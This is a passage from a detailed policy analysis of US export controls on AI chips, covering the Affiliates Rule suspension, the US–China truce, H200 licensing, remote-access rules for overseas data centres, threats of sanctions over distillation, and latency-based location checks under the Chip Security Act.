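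BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Some of them had allegedly helped Inspur get around the restrictions in the meantime.

BIS explained in the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025) that listed companies could keep creating subsidiaries, and that it needed a new regulation each time to add them to the list. The rule moved much of the work of identifying subsidiaries to exporters, who would have to find out who owned their customers. BIS expected the rule to generate about 245 extra licence applications a year, less than 1% of the number it processes.

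From 29 September 2025, the restrictions covered any foreign company in which listed parties together owned at least 50%, directly or through other companies. OFAC has long used the same threshold.

Suppose two listed companies, A and B, own 30% and 20% of a server distributor in Malaysia. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers the distributor, and BIS applies the stricter of the two owners' licensing terms to it. If BIS presumes refusal for B but reviews applications for A case by case, it will presume refusal for the distributor, even though B has the smaller stake. If the distributor owns half of a data-centre company in Thailand, the rule covers that company too, although A and B's combined indirect share of it is only 25%.

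If B sold one percentage point of the distributor to an unlisted investor, the listed share would fall to 49% and the restrictions would no longer apply automatically. An exporter would still have to treat the stake as a warning sign, and BIS could still list the distributor by name. But the test measures ownership rather than control, so a listed company could appoint most of the distributor's board without triggering it. The rule is also of little use against a smuggler who registers a shell company in a friend's name.

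Restrictions on a listed company extend to the businesses it owns but not to its parent. The rule would have covered Speedmatrix if Megaspeed owned at least half of it. BIS would still have had to list Swiftdata separately, which *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* identifies as Megaspeed's owner.

### The exchange at Busan

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
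| 29 September 2025 | Puts the Affiliates Rule into force | |
| 9 October 2025 | Makes its last Entity List additions for 13 months | Issues new controls on rare earths and magnets |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the October controls |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its own suspension to the same date |
| 24 November 2026 | | Extends the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |

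The two governments reached the truce at Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Mondaq (2026) describes the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls as a direct exchange. According to the National Law Review, China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, which in effect removed some controls dating from 2023.

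BIS did not mention the deal in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), saying only that it would continue to evaluate American interests. Baker McKenzie points out that the suspension applies to listed companies everywhere. The truce with China therefore also helped subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, unless OFAC's own ownership rule blocked them.

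Under the terms of BIS's suspension, the rule's restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the agency acted again. On 23 September, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January. He said that some Chinese "deliverables" had "not been perfect", according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China extend trade truce to January 10*. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough of other American farm products.

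BIS published the matching extension on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension. China extended its pause on rare earth export curbs the same day (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). In early December, the Affiliates Rule was still due to return when the extended suspension ended. Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet in Miami in mid-December, which would give them a chance to postpone it again.

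### What exporters did in the meantime

A company that already checked its customers' owners to comply with OFAC's rules had little to change. A company that only compared customers' names with a government list had to obtain ownership data, and it had good reason to delay doing so if it expected the suspension to continue.

Some companies apparently did wait to prepare. Less than two weeks before the rule was due back, the law firm Dechert advised clients to move quickly if they had "paused or deprioritized" their preparations (*BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2026). Law firms sell this kind of advice, and none gave figures for how many companies had stopped preparing. A former BIS official said major companies were updating their contracts before 10 January, according to the National Law Review. Useful clauses would require customers to disclose their owners and report a change of control, and would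 let the seller hold or cancel a shipment.

Between Bessent's announcement and the formal extension, companies had to guess whether the rule would return in November. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) warned at the time that the government had not explicitly confirmed a further suspension. A company that wrongly expected the suspension to continue could have faced strict liability for its next shipment.

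Even specialists disagreed about what the suspension covered. BIS had suspended every change the rule made. One of those changes required exporters who knew that a listed party owned part of a customer, but could not establish how much, to resolve the question or seek a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) told exporters that this duty still applied. ArentFox Schiff (2025) had feared this sort of confusion from a rule that was suspended but not repealed.

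### Companies approved for listing but never listed

With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS could restrict a new subsidiary only by listing it, but it had stopped listing companies. It had added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to Senator Warren's July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee. At that pace it would have added about 520 between 9 October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing on 23 November 2026, but it added none.

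The committee that decides on listings approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decisions. This account comes from two unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report. The report also cites several people who said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the gap, but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

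If the account is accurate, staff shortages explain very little of the gap, because officials had already chosen the companies and voted, and BIS only had to publish the result. The account also makes it more plausible that Commerce held up Megaspeed's listing after other agencies had agreed to it.

The delay probably mattered more for obscure companies than for DeepSeek and CXMT, which are famous enough for any American supplier to be wary of them. A supplier may have no warning about an obscure company that isn't listed. One of Reuters' sources said that several of the companies awaiting listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, and another said that dozens had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

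### From refusing chips to licensing them

In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the ban in July and issued the first licences in August, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. The US government was to receive 15% of the sales. China then told its companies not to use the H20, citing security concerns.

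Some analysts thought China was holding out for a better chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. If so, it succeeded in December, when Trump agreed to allow exports of the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers almost six times as powerful. Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks also supported the decision, though not mainly because of the truce. They reportedly believed it would help Nvidia compete with Huawei without letting China overtake the United States.

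The January 2026 rule that replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review requires sellers to have each product tested in the United States and to certify that American customers will not face shortages, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. The government also takes 25% of the sales.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the number of licensed chips. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, or 26%. The approved total is more than six times CNAS's median estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024.

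Four buyers that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips: Tencent with 150,000, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and BYD with 4,000. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS granted the licences. Tencent accounted for 17% of all the approved chips, compared with 31% for the four companies together.

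Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China. At the $23,000 to $35,000 per chip seen in the smuggling cases, that would be about 70,000 to 105,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

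Beijing caused some of the delay, because it did not let its companies buy the H200 until the middle of 2026. Its regulators had considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The approvals therefore show how much computing power BIS was prepared to let China have, but they are a poor measure of how much China gained.

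### Did the concessions buy anything?

If a threat works only when the target expects relief for giving in, suspending the Affiliates Rule succeeded. American companies kept their supply of rare earths, and China renewed its part of the deal a year later.

The US gain looks smaller given the timing, because China issued its October controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. If those controls were a response to the rule, the exchange mostly returned both sides to where they had been in mid-September. The general licences are better evidence that the United States made a net gain, because they also relaxed older Chinese controls.

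In September 2025 BIS wrote that the "legally distinct" test was "not sufficient" to protect national security, but in November it went back to using that test as part of the trade deal with China. In the published accounts of the deal, China promised minerals and farm purchases but nothing about diversion. A listed company could therefore go on buying through subsidiaries and still benefit from the suspension. Washington could use the rule as leverage over the Chinese government only by suspending it, which meant that the rule no longer deterred the companies it was written for.

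That leverage lasts only while Beijing believes the rule might return. Bessent said China had fallen short of its commitments, yet the United States extended the truce. Extending it by two months rather than a year kept up some pressure. If the administration brought the rule back in January because China was still falling short, the case for using it as a bargaining tool would be much stronger. Another extension would suggest that China can deliver only part of what it promised and still keep the rule suspended.

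The United States' gains from its other concessions are less clear. Reuters' sources described the pause in listings as a way to avoid trouble, not as part of an exchange. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, said the United States didn't seem to have got much of consequence for allowing H200 sales. The 25% charge on $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget. This revenue also gives the government a financial reason to keep approving licences.

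### Who learns that enforcement is negotiable

Critics of the truce think it showed China that American controls can be negotiated away. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the lack of listings showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". China had already seen Trump lift the ban on ZTE in 2018. In 2025, only three weeks after issuing its rare-earth controls, it won the suspension of a rule that affected thousands of companies' customers around the world.

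Yet the United States kept some controls and continued to enforce them. Before the Busan meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked a proposal to sell China a reduced version of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chip. During the truce, BIS imposed the maximum fine on Applied Materials for supplying SMIC, and prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro.

Beijing has good reason to think it can bargain over new rules and listings of Chinese companies. American manufacturers that break existing rules can't use rare earths as leverage, as Beijing can, and the large fines of 2026 suggest that the truce did not protect them. Chinese buyers can benefit from their government's bargaining power, but they can't be sure Beijing will use it for them.

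### China's power to retaliate

China refines 91% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). If listing a Chinese company were worth $1 billion to the United States, and losing access to rare earths would cost it $20 billion, the listing would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a cut-off by less than five percentage points. That would be true even if BIS doubled its staff and proved its case conclusively.

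Government spending on mines, refineries and magnet factories could help, but these take years to build, and funding them is not BIS's job. In November Trump said the United States would catch up with China within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic and predicts that China will dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

Retaliation also hurts China, which loses sales and gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries. China may therefore tolerate more enforcement than American officials expect. It had warned of countermeasures over the November 2026 restrictions on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Yet on 24 November, the day after BIS listed Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban.

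This was a limited test, because all seven companies that BIS listed were in Southeast Asia and China's extension was short. But it gives some reason to doubt that publishing the other approved listings would have ended the truce. Beijing can still respond when its suspensions of mineral controls expire in January.

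## Controls on remote computing and AI models

The data-centre restrictions that Beijing warned against in November 2026 apply to chips that may never enter China. Customs officers can't stop a Chinese developer from renting those chips abroad. They also can't stop it from copying a finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers, or from using distillation, which means putting millions of questions to an American model and training its own model on the answers.

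| What the developer does | What crosses a border | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a smuggled server | A machine with serial numbers | Sellers, freight companies and customs |
| Rents computing power | Data and instructions | The data centre and its customers |
| Copies a model's weights | A file | The company that owns the model |
| Distils a model | Questions and answers | The company that runs the model |

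Even a very large model is easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the model would fit on a portable hard drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection could send it abroad in just over six hours. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights for anyone to download. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but they might not notice a theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

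### A rule that BIS never enforced

The US government tried to control both chips and weights worldwide in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy American chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a national cap on computing power. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of advanced models.

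Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS could formally rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS took 18 months to do so. In the regulation that removed the rule, on 19 November 2026, BIS wrote that it "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports.

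In the meantime, BIS replaced it with a narrower warning. A foreign company that trained an AI model for a Chinese company could be added to the Entity List if the model might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. To deter others, BIS would need to list a company as an example, but it stopped listing companies that autumn.

Dropping a rule openly does less harm to an agency's reputation than ignoring violations of a rule it claims to enforce. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule openly in May 2025, so it was not pretending to enforce it. But companies learned that a major control could disappear within four months when the government changed. Companies that had waited to prepare for the rule saved the legal fees that others had wasted.

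Chinese companies and Asian data centres also had good reason to think that renting chips would remain lawful. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) reports estimates by the investment firm Natixis that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Natixis also cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad, about two-thirds of it in South-East Asia. The region would then supply roughly 15% of the computing power China uses.

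Lenders have been financing these data centres with large syndicated loans since 2023, so the boom began before BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. Still, 18 more months of building made a later crackdown more expensive. Much of the cost falls on Asian operators and their banks rather than on American companies, which makes it easier for Washington to accept.

### The threshold for data centres

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS grants no exceptions for small orders or trusted sellers, but it considers applications case by case rather than presuming that it will refuse them.

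The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". To work out a chip's score, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into Nvidia chips:

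| Chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Buying 758 H100s would cost about $27 million at the $35,000 per chip that Greg Lui allegedly paid for servers. This is a low threshold for an industry that borrows billions. Natixis expects the threshold to cover almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

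BIS counts all the Chinese customers of a data centre together, and it treats separate sites as one if they share computing work. A developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, or 7,000 in all, without any data centre crossing the threshold. It could use the chips for smaller experiments or to run its models for customers, though it could not easily combine them for one very large training run.

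The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent more computing power in Virginia than in Johor. This difference has some justification, since American agents can serve a subpoena in Virginia.

Another exemption covers computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, provided the exporter reports it to BIS. An inspector can't tell by looking at a server whether it is recommending products or training a chatbot.

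### Country licences and the end of the weights control

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies no matter who rents the chips, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for American-owned companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. This gives Malaysia a direct reason to help American investigators, because its data centres may get their chips sooner if it does.

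BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) mentions import restrictions, Entity List designations, downgrading a country's status under the export rules, and temporarily banning exports to the foreign parties involved. Such penalties would also hurt lawful buyers, so they are most credible against countries that Washington is willing to offend.

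A country's treatment under export controls can depend heavily on wider politics. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence. It cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its promises to invest in American AI infrastructure, as well as its commitment to prevent diversion.

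In the same November rule, BIS removed the licence requirement for model weights, along with the foreign direct product rule that had extended it to weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The practical loss was probably small, because BIS had never enforced the requirement and thieves would have ignored it. The requirement would have mattered more for an American developer that wanted to put a secret model on servers abroad, since a large company would probably have obeyed. Such a developer now has to rely more on its own security, and prosecutors have to use hacking or trade-secret laws to punish a theft.

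### Who has to know the customer

A company selling AI servers to a data centre must now obtain details of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of the businesses that rent its chips. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

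A data centre that installs chips for a Japanese customer also needs permission to rent them later to a Chinese one, because BIS treats the change as a new transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that didn't help import the chips, and to American companies' data centres abroad. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the seller must in many cases warn the buyer about this in writing, so the operator can't easily claim that it didn't know.

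The hardest cases involve a middleman. Suppose that a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model on behalf of a developer in Beijing. The rule covers this arrangement, but the data-centre operator deals only with the start-up, which can lie about whom the model is for. The server maker knows even less and relies on what the operator tells it, so the same lie can mislead it too.

*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Those that don't may face restrictions on their future supplies. This threat is serious for an operator planning to expand, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs.

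### How BIS could detect a breach

An end-use check is designed to find missing servers. When servers are rented out remotely, they are genuine and where they should be, so even a well-run visit can reveal nothing. To identify the user, an officer would need to see contracts, invoices, bank payments and login records, and even these might lead only to a middleman.

BIS can obtain some records without going abroad. It can demand a seller's file on a data centre, as it did with Nvidia's sales records for Megaspeed. The monthly reports that sellers must file on shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries will show where many of the chips went. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. BIS would have reason to investigate an operator that used far more electricity than its declared customers could account for,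 but power figures can't show who those customers are.

The most useful records, the logs of who used which chips and when, belong to the data centre. A Malaysian data-centre company can refuse an American request for them unless Malaysia's government intervenes. BIS can respond by adding the company to the Entity List or refusing licences for future chips, neither of which requires proof of a violation. BIS will probably rely on these threats more often than on fines.

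A small case from October 2026 shows that BIS can punish violations that involve almost no physical goods. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical-design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). It had supplied Huawei's Japanese subsidiary with USB keys that unlocked its software, and had kept offering automatic updates to a customer after BIS listed that customer. But Lambda was within reach of American law, and its distributors' paperwork named the final customers. BIS may have neither advantage when a foreign data centre rents chips to a shell company.

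### Doubts about the legal authority

BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. It now maintains that some rentals of computing power have been illegal since 2023. An October 2023 control requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS interprets this control as having always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

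The old advice and the new reading do not strictly contradict each other, because the advice was about the rental service and the 2023 control covers exports of the chips. But a company charged over an old rental could argue that BIS had given it no fair warning. It could add that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the agency power over remote access, and that Congress never passed it. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

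These doubts weaken the request for self-disclosures, because even a lower penalty gives a company little reason to report conduct that a court might find was lawful. The new rule gives much clearer notice for conduct after 19 November 2026, so the first penalties are more likely to hold up in court if BIS bases them on that later conduct.

BIS may also be unenthusiastic about the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government. The officials who must enforce the rule therefore work in a different department from those who wrote it. The National Security Council's support may help, provided its staff stay interested after press coverage of Megaspeed fades.

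### Threats over distillation

Distillation is legal, and developers in many countries use it, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It can transfer selected skills from a leading model to a smaller one that is cheaper to run, though it can't reproduce everything the leading model does. The American complaint is that some Chinese companies distill models covertly, on an industrial scale and without the owners' permission.

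On 23 July 2026, about a week after Kimi K3 came out, Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when such conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property. Four days later, the state-run China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment.

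In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Yet *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had listed no one for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. The November listings concerned Megaspeed. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek remained off the list even though a government committee had approved its listing in 2025.

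The government could list a developer on the same low standard of proof it used for Megaspeed. Financial sanctions would probably rest on the President's emergency powers, which are also broad.

A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American hardware and software, but it would not obviously stop the developer from querying an American model, because BIS has traditionally held that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Blocking sanctions from the Treasury would fit the offence better, because they would forbid American companies to deal with the developer at all.

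Most of the evidence would have to come from the AI companies' logs. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of news reports, Anthropic has reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspects were attempts to collect training data. Alibaba, Moonshot and the Beijing developer Z.AI were possibly involved, though they denied the accusations or did not comment. To use the logs in a case, officials would have to show who was behind each account, which might be in the name of a reseller or an invented customer. They would also have to distinguish distillation from ordinary heavy use, since a busy software company can ask Claude for thousands of long answers a day.

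Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning look more suspicious. OpenAI says it disrupted one such effort and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. That link does not show whether they were working for Moonshot or whether the answers were used to train one of its models. Moonshot denies that K3's improvements came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse, so the government would need its own engineers to check the evidence, but BIS has been losing engineers.

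### Who is acting on the threats

Data centres and their lenders have reacted quickly to the November rule. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), the head of the trading firm Liquid Compute says operators in Asia are offering spare computing power to American customers. The firm's index for renting a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This drop is weak evidence of the rule's effect by itself, because the price had already been falling in October, before BIS released the rule, and was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

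The banks' behaviour is more convincing. 聯合新聞網 reports that Singapore's three largest banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, have followed Citi and Standard Chartered in reviewing their data-centre clients. They want to know who uses the chips and want proof that the clients comply with the American rules. Natixis also mentions a frozen $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware. As in India, the American threat seems to work on banks. Banks can also demand documents that a foreign agency can't.

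Operators can't easily ignore their banks. According to a model that Natixis cites, a cluster of B200s bought mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. This also tempts operators to cheat, because one that loses its Chinese tenants and can't replace them may default within months, while a penalty from BIS might be years away. The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom* reports that the rating agency Fitch sees the greatest risk at heavily indebted operators with many Chinese customers, and BIS might do well to look at those operators first.

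Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of every six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. Its last three major models came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At that pace, Kimi K4 would arrive around January 2027, but GSMinfo reports that it could slip to mid-2027.

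The forecast shows how much a complete cut-off would hurt Moonshot, but not how likely Moonshot thinks one is. The company clearly needs computing power. In July 2026, when renting it abroad was still widely regarded as lawful, Moonshot had to stop accepting new K3 subscribers because it was running out.

Moonshot's actions are better evidence of what it expects. It has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Its search for computing power in Europe is harder to interpret, because the data-centre rule applies there too. Moonshot may be hoping that BIS will license a European operator or pay less attention to Europe than to Malaysia.

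The rule is less of a threat to other Chinese developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the threat of losing rented Nvidia chips will matter less, however well BIS enforces the rule.

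The threat of sanctions over distillation seems to have had much less effect. Z.AI has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Anthropic, for example, now prevents users from altering the history of a conversation, which makes its model's reasoning harder to extract. Moonshot reportedly responded to such obstacles by turning to models from Google and Meta. If that second-hand report is right, Bessent's threat did not persuade Moonshot to give up distillation.

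## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

A data centre's records can show who is renting a chip, and the chip itself can help show which country it is in. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

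### What the bill would require

As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a later text from its Republican sponsor, Huizenga (2026), gives the department more time and more choice.

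| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce must do | Date if the President signs on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible methods and their costs | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and start requiring checks | 31 December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether to strengthen the checks | From 31 December 2028 |

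The requirement would apply to chips for AI data centres when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover chips already installed abroad until someone re-exported or transferred them.

Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be part of the chip or separate from it. The mechanism could be a periodic audit of the site, a signal that reveals the chip's rough location, or a statement from a trusted company, usually an American one, that all its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department could vary the method by region and company. For example, it might accept a statement from an American cloud provider in Ireland but require signals from a start-up in Malaysia.

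The final rule "may include" a duty for sellers to tell BIS when a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when someone has tampered with the mechanism, but it doesn't have to. Without these reports, BIS might never learn that a chip had disappeared. Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and user, so that BIS would know which chips to look for, and make designers, sellers and distributors supply the information.

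In a law journal note, Shao (2026) criticised the bill for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. Huizenga's text does treat any violation as a violation of ECRA, so a seller that ignored the rule would risk the usual penalties. It is looser about what Commerce must do. The March version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it, so if the department opposed strict checks, it could recommend weak ones. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures.

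On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last agreement the bill needed to join the defence package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had changed it very little. By 5 December, leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The Trump administration had commented on the package's chip measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably become law, though senators were still disputing unrelated clauses on Israel.

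### Measuring distance by delay

Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that they can use to sign messages. To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Another computer can't answer in the chip's place because it doesn't have the key.

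Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables bend and equipment along the route takes time to pass the signal on.

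Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from the server, so a chip there would need almost 20 milliseconds to reply. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out China. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km from the city. The chip would have to reply in about one millisecond, which would put it within 100 km of the server.

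This is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a licensed data centre from a nearby warehouse.

A cheater can easily slow a reply. The delay makes it impossible to prove whether the chip is in China or Malaysia, so the trick works only if BIS lets inconclusive results pass. Making a reply faster is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre to make a distant chip seem closer. This could fool a test based on normal internet speeds, but not one based on the speed of light. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator might use that figure instead. A 10-millisecond round trip from Singapore would then put the chip within 1,500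 km of the city, which still rules out Hainan.

Taking control of a landmark server would be a more serious attack, since the attacker could then invent the results. But the simplest way to evade the test is not to reply, which a smuggler can do by keeping the chip off the public internet. A chip in a box can't reply either. A missing reply therefore proves very little, though a good reply is strong evidence that a chip hasn't been diverted.

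IAPS estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the landmark servers alone at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest figure is only about the price of 45 of the H100 servers that Greg Lui allegedly bought. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the test.

### How many chips to inspect

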